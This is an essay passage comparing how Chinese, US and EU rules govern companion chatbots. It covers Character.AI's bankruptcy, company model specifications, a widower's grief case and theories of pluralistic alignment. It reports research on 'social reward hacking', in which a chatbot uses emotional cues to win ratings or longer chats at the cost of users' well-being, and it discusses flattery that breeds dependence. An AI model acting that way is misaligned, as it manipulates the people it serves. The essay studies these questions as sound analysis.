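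Character.AI settled with the families in January 2026 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The business was weak even apart from the lawsuits. By Wang's figures, it had 20 million monthly users in 2025 and revenue of about $30 million, or $1.50 per user for the year, which had to cover computing, staff and lawyers. Its founders had also left for Google in 2024. Losing teenage users and paying for litigation would have weakened it further, but without the company's accounts nobody can say by how much.

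The bankruptcy put users' private conversations up for sale. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. In its announcement of the sale (2026), Character.AI promises that the service will continue and that adults' data will move with it, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not.

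A company's bankruptcy limits what people injured by its chatbot can recover by suing. Bankruptcy normally halts cases against the company, and claimants without security must share whatever remains after secured creditors are paid. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the business free of most old claims. A family that sues late may therefore win its case but recover very little, unless another company with more money shares liability, as Garcia alleged of Google.

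## What the differences suggest about aligning AI with contested values

Aligning an AI system means making it behave according to intended goals and values. Developers usually start with a specification, a document that describes how the model should respond in different situations, and then train the model to follow it. The companion chatbot laws contain parts of such a specification. From July 2027, a companion chatbot in California should not tell a child that it has feelings. Under Article 19 of the Chinese rules, a companion chatbot should not answer a goodbye with a teaser. An engineer can turn either rule into training examples by pairing a user's message with an acceptable reply and an unacceptable one.

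The laws mainly list what a chatbot must not say, so they leave most conversations unregulated. They don't determine, for example, how a chatbot should reply to a man who misses his wife. The Chinese state makes some of these remaining choices in advance, including political ones, while Western legislators mostly leave them to the company.

### What China writes into the model

In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 8(1) of the Chinese rules bars companions from generating content that harms national security, honour or interests, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, or goes against core socialist values. It also bars "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that contradict the Communist Party's own. The same item lists terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, gambling and rumours.

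The core socialist values are twelve terms that the Party adopted in 2012. They include patriotism, harmony and friendship, but also democracy and freedom. Few people anywhere would object to these words, so their effect depends on who interprets them, which for chatbots is mainly the CAC.

Article 11 extends these values to training data, both for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and for later fine-tuning. The data must come from lawful sources and meet the requirements of core socialist values. Selecting the training data affects the model more deeply than filtering its output for forbidden sentences, because a model that has rarely seen an argument will be worse at making it.

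The article also directs providers to make outputs safer through methods such as negative sampling and adversarial training. Developers collect unwanted replies, including some that testers deliberately provoke, and train the model to avoid them. Western companies use similar methods. The same procedure can teach a model not to praise self-harm or not to discuss the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989.

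China's 2024 technical standard for generative AI illustrates such requirements in practice. Developers may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful as the standard defines those terms. They must also test the model on questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. A company therefore cannot comply by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

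The companion rules combine these political requirements with user protections. Item 5 of the same list bans catering to users in ways that cause dependence. A provider's security assessment covers its training data as well as its response to suicidal users, and the CAC oversees both.

The two purposes can be hard to separate in a conversation. A woman might tell her companion chatbot every night that local officials demolished her house and cheated her of compensation. A friend might well agree with her, but a company has two reasons to train its model not to, because agreement could count both as excessive catering and as content that harms the state's interests. If the chatbot changes the subject, neither she nor an outside researcher can tell which reason explains it. Less flattery might do her good, but a companion that won't take a justified complaint seriously could leave her more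 isolated.

Political rules matter more for a companion than for a search engine because users trust a companion more. Goutbeek cites experiments in which conversations with an AI shifted voters' preferences by two to three percentage points, about four times the effect of traditional advertising. Studies have so far found little effect on elections, possibly because nobody has trained the models to pursue a particular political result. Goutbeek worries about commercial and political pressure on chatbots in Europe, but a state that sets a model's values has the same opportunity to influence users' political views.

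The protective duties also produce information that officials could misuse, because a provider must know a user's emergency contact, look for extreme emotions and keep logs. The reported enforcement since July has concerned sexual content, labels and children, so there is no public evidence that officials have used the companion rules to find dissidents. The protections do not depend on the political requirements, which are older than the companion rules and also apply to other Chinese chatbots. Another country could copy the right to leave a conversation without copying Article 8(1).

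### What Western laws leave to companies

Western rules also rest on values. EU consumer law is meant to protect customers' informed choice, and notices that a chatbot is not human serve the same purpose. In the United States, free speech protections limit what a state can forbid a chatbot to say. For children, legislators give safety more weight than choice.

Western governments sometimes try to influence a model's views too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers government purchases, so it doesn't apply to companion chatbots sold to the public.

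None of this specifies how affectionate a chatbot may be with an adult, how often it should disagree with him or whether it should encourage him to see his friends. Some companies answer these questions in their own documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, had a rule called "Respect real-world ties", which barred the model from any relationship that undermined a user's capacity or desire for meaningful contact with people. In one example, when a user confesses romantic feelings, the model should reply warmly and may tell him that such feelings are all right if they do not make him withdraw from his life, but it should not claim to feel a special connection too.

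OpenAI placed this rule at the "root" level, which neither users nor the developers of other apps can override. The rule closely resembles Article 8(5) of the Chinese rules, so an American company had adopted a limit for adults that American legislatures had not. The CAC can order a provider to correct a breach of Article 8(5), but OpenAI can change its own rule at any time.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,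 choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to everyone affected and to relevant social norms. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the intended character of the company's Claude models, is more specific about reliance. It says Claude should not encourage heavy use or reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic hopes people will return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because they benefit from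 it and not out of compulsion.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Outsiders also have trouble judging progress, because the companies choose the measures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance. It reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut by 65% to 80% the responses that fell short of desired behaviour, as defined by OpenAI.

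Goutbeek sees this as a question of sovereignty. A handful of non-European companies own the systems that millions of Europeans confide in, so the values in those systems are a matter of public interest. The argument applies even if the values are good. A French user may be happy with OpenAI's rule on real-world ties and still object that nobody accountable to French voters helped write it.

### A widower who wants to talk to his wife

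A company or government deciding how a chatbot should treat users can prioritize at least four things: what users ask for now, what they would endorse on reflection, their long-term welfare, or the interests of their families and society. These usually lead to the same reply, but they diverge when a 68-year-old man whose wife died in the spring gives a chatbot ten years of her messages and asks it to speak as her every evening. He knows it is a machine. His daughter finds the idea grotesque and fears he will stop visiting her.

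| Target | What the chatbot would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What he asks for now | Speak as his wife every evening | He is asking during the worst months of his grief |
| What he would endorse on reflection | Discuss the idea with him first, then follow his considered answer | The conversations may change what he endorses |
| His long-term welfare | Speak as her only as long as it seems to help | Nobody knows which mourners it helps |
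| The interests of family and society | Give weight to his daughter's worries and his late wife's wishes | Other people get a say in how he grieves |

No law in the four systems clearly forbids the first option. China bans virtual relatives only for minors, though if he counts as elderly, Article 15 requires the provider to warn him of risks and guide him in healthy use. Yang (2026) reports in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended custom characters, including recreations of the dead, so he might still have had to look for another app.

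OpenAI's new Spec comes closest to the second option. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning against two opposite mistakes: seeking only immediate approval, which makes a model of little use when a request is unwise, and privately deciding what a person "really" wants, which replaces the person's judgment with the model's. The model should therefore raise things the user may have overlooked, but not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

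The Spec's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, and he will probably know by the next morning whether he does. A widower may need a year to find out whether his conversations with a chatbot helped him, and by then he will have had hundreds of them. The email example fits Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

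Serving his long-term welfare would require knowing how the conversations affect grief. Psychologists once advised mourners to detach themselves from the dead, but many now accept that a continuing bond can be healthy, and plenty of widowers talk to a photograph. Most people recover without treatment. A 2017 review by Marie Lundorff and colleagues estimated that about one bereaved adult in ten develops prolonged grief, which is lasting and disabling. For the other nine, an intervention by the chatbot might do more harm than good.

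There is very little evidence on chatbots that imitate the dead. In 2023 Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots in their grief. The mourners generally found them helpful, and some felt better able to deal with other people afterwards. But we can't generalize from ten people who chose to use a chatbot to mourners as a whole. Yang mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users in which companions eased loneliness, but long-term use was linked to more anxiety and depression. This link may exist because people who were already getting worse kept using the chatbots for longer.

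Even with perfect evidence, his welfare and his considered wishes could conflict. He might understand that hearing from her every night will slow his recovery and decide that it is worth it. A chatbot that followed his considered wishes would continue the nightly conversations. If it cut them down to protect his welfare, he could reasonably ask why that was the company's business.

His late wife also has an interest, because she never agreed to the chatbot. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argued in 2024 that companies should seek consent from the person whose data they use, before that person dies, and from the person who will talk to the chatbot. They also argued for a dignified way to retire such chatbots. His daughter's claim is weaker than her mother's, because her disgust is not an injury, but she can fairly ask that the chatbot not discourage his visits.

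Chinese scholars have proposed giving relatives more power in some cases. Dong and Wang would require a provider to get a designated contact's consent before offering emotional companionship to someone with a mental illness or intellectual disability. They also say the contact should warn and advise, not control access to the service. These positions seem to conflict, because if the widower were depressed and had named his daughter as his contact, her refusal would end the conversations.

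The chatbot could settle the terms with him before it first speaks as his wife, rather than guess. It could ask how often he wants to talk, how he would know it was going badly, and when he would like to review the arrangement. It should ask in its own voice, because he will find it harder to refuse a question that seems to come from her. A week's pause before each review would let him judge the conversations from some distance. He could still make mistakes, but he would be judging by standards he set himself.

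### Theories of alignment under disagreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished similar targets, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. Gabriel argued that people have disagreed about morality for millennia and will continue to, so the task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can accept. This can be done without first discovering the true morality.

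Gabriel considered several ways to find principles for aligning AI when people disagree about values. One is to look for principles that different moral traditions already support, such as human rights. Another is to combine people's views through voting or similar procedures. A third, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to have people choose rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in the society those rules will govern.

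Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in five studies with 2,508 participants, published in 2023. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping a group in which some members were better placed than others. Those who did not know their own position more often chose to help the worst-off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them.

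The result suggests that people who did not know whether they would become casual or dependent users of companion chatbots would accept some limits to protect the dependent ones. But everyone in the experiment could see who was worst off, which is less clear with chatbots. Among widowers, it could be the man who cannot stop talking to a chatbot that imitates his late wife, or the man who has lost his only comfort because of a rule.

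Gabriel looks for what people can agree on, taking their views as given, but a companion chatbot can change those views. Hannah Rose Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues therefore introduced socioaffective alignment in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). It concerns how an AI behaves within a relationship in which the user's preferences and perceptions keep changing, partly because of the AI. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to get a short-term reward, such as a good rating or a longer conversation, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being.

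The best test of this idea so far is Kirk's later trial, in which people came to want a relationship-seeking AI more while liking it less. The paper on socioaffective alignment suggests judging an AI by whether it supports the basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. But in the survey of Chinese companion users by Liu, Shih and colleagues, people who said their companion met these needs scored higher on dependence. A company would therefore have to look at whether users meet these needs in the rest of their lives, which it can barely observe.

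Pluralistic alignment starts from the differences between users. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms of it in 2024. A model can present the range of reasonable views, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or vary its answers in the same proportions as the opinions of a given population. The first works well for advice. If the widower asks whether it is healthy to talk to an imitation of his wife, the model can explain why a Catholic priest, a grief counsellor and his daughter might answer differently. But when he asks it to speak as her, it can't act on all three opinions, because it has to either play the role or refuse.

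Current models seem to offer less variety than people want. Sorensen and colleagues found some evidence that standard alignment training makes a model's answers less representative of the variety in a population. In a 2025 study by Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues, the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. If every model gives a similar answer, asking people to pick the better of two will not reveal what other answer they would have preferred. PRISM, an earlier project led by Kirk, collected 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The models' rankings depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. These projects mostly studied single conversations, so they give developers little evidence about how people want a companion to behave after a year.

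### Whether culture explains the laws

One explanation for the different laws is that Chinese culture is collectivist and puts social ties first, while Western culture is individualist and puts personal choice first. Some of the rules fit this explanation. Article 8(5) protects a user's relationships as well as the user, and Article 13 brings in a relative or another contact in an emergency. Western laws for adults rely more on notices and then let people decide for themselves.

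Studies of attitudes fit the cultural explanation less well. In 2024, Xiao Ge and colleagues asked people what they wanted from an ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it, and they were more willing to let it influence them. The researchers attribute this to a view of the self as connected to other people and to its surroundings. If they are right, the culture that supposedly explains China's restrictions also makes companion chatbots more attractive.

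Dunigan Folk, Chenyu Wu and Steven Heine found a similar result in 2025 in two studies with 1,659 participants. Students of East Asian background in the first study, and Chinese and Japanese adults in the second, were more positive about bonding with a chatbot than their Western counterparts. Their greater tendency to see human qualities in technology helped explain the difference. Both teams' findings count against the idea that the Chinese rules reflect a popular dislike of artificial relationships. However, neither team asked what the law should be, and someone who likes chatbot companions may also want the state to restrain the companies that sell them.

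Japan also fits the cultural explanation poorly. Psychologists often group it with China as collectivist, yet its main AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties for companies and no rules on emotional dependence.

People in China also disagree with one another. On RedNote, some users defended their companions as a response to loneliness and family conflict. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Phoebe Zhang's (2026) column in the Hong Kong newspaper *South China Morning Post*, describes a woman whose acquaintances called her melodramatic when she talked about her misfortunes, and who felt that only the AI listened. Zhang wants policymakers to do more for people seeking comfort. Even Yang's article in the state-run *Beijing Review* opens with a sympathetic portrait of a 78-year-old retired teacher who says her children have their own lives and who values an assistant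 that never hurries her.

Dong and Wang have a different objection to the present rules. They believe safety should come first when it conflicts with industry growth, but they warn that rules that are too strict or too early would raise costs and hold back new products. They would have providers assess each user before opening the most immersive features, rather than treat all adults alike. A broker similarly checks whether a risky investment suits a client. Users could challenge the assessment and ask for a human review.

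Western lawmakers do not consistently defer to individual choice. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, even to adults who understand what they are getting. The GUARD Act would keep companions from minors even if their parents agreed, so it defers to families no more than Article 14 does, while the European Parliament would let parents decide from the age of 13. Western legislators disagree with each other about children at least as much as they disagree with China.

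Institutions explain much of the difference in rules that culture does not explain. The CAC can write binding rules without a legislative vote, and it already had age checks and minor modes from earlier campaigns against internet addiction. An American state that tried to ban excessive flattery of adults would have to defend the ban in court as a restriction on speech. Culture may still influence how officials justify a rule and how readily people accept it, but nobody has measured how much.

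A law is therefore weak evidence of what the people who live under it value. This is especially true of Article 8(1), because Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who wrote it and take a risk if they campaign against it. Surveys only partly solve this problem. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that over 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. When the survey method hid individual answers, the figure was between 50% and 70%. A developer who trained a model on the direct answers would overstate how much people agree with the state. But even the lower figures show considerable support, so it would be just as wrong to assume that Chinese users secretly share American views.

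Democratic laws do not simply record public opinion either. California's legislature passed the stricter AB 1064, and one governor's veto stopped it.

### A shared minimum, regional versions or user choice

A developer that sells in many countries can respond to these disagreements in three main ways. It can apply a minimum that everyone accepts, build different versions for different places, or let users choose.

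Chinese and Western rules already share some requirements that could form part of a common minimum. China, California and New York all require a response when a user expresses suicidal intent. Those three and the EU require companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, at least where this is not obvious. Most of these jurisdictions also try to keep sexual content away from children. Human rights could provide further shared standards. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, published by the Integrity Institute, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urge Anthropic to tie the undefined ethical terms in its constitution to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

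The main objection is that what governments agree on is not the same as the list of human rights. The Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression, which Article 8(1) restricts heavily. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that makes this freedom binding, but has never ratified it. Beijing will not agree to a minimum that includes free expression, but leaving it out gives up something that many users, including Chinese ones, care about. Neither version would settle what to do for the widower.

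A company can avoid the need for agreement by making regional versions, either giving the same model different instructions in each country or training separate models. In 2025, OpenAI limited this in its own consumer products. Local versions could override only the weakest level of rule in the Spec, except to comply with the law, and the company promised to be open about significant changes that local laws required. Mowshowitz reports that these principles did not change in 2026. OpenAI encourages but does not require other companies to follow them in apps built on its models.

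The exception for legal compliance is broad enough to cover Article 8(1). This illustrates the main objection to regional versions, that they treat a government's requirements as its people's values. The woman whose house the officials demolished would get a companion that those officials' superiors approve of, and the justification would be respect for her culture. Someone who moved from Chengdu to Toronto would also get a different version, even though the move itself doesn't change their values.

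Values trained into a model can also remain when the model is used in other countries. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a rival government, but others had noticed the problem too. Earlier that year the American company Perplexity had retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 topics that the company said were censored in China. A company abroad can therefore undo some of what Article 11 requires if it knows what to look for.

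Letting users choose treats them as individuals, whatever their government thinks. OpenAI gave a version of this argument in March 2026 when it explained why its models follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves what is good for society. If the models decided, OpenAI would be judging moral questions on everyone's behalf. Adults can also undo their choices. A man who finds his companion chatbot too cold can change a setting, but he can't do much about a law or how the model was trained.

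However, a companion can influence the choice. A user who has grown attached to an adoring character will probably choose to keep it adoring, and the users who depend on it most have the strongest reason to do so. The choice also affects people other than the user, such as the widower's daughter. And a company can steer most users by selecting the default, because few people change their settings.

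A delay could reduce the problem of influence. British gambling sites must let customers lower their spending limits at once, but an increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours. A companion could work the same way. The widower could cut back the evening conversations immediately, but if he asked for more of them, he would have to wait until the next day and could confirm the request outside the conversation with the imitation of his wife. The delay would be a minor inconvenience if he still wanted the change in the morning. It would not help users who never set a limit, and many of the loneliest users may see no reason to set one.
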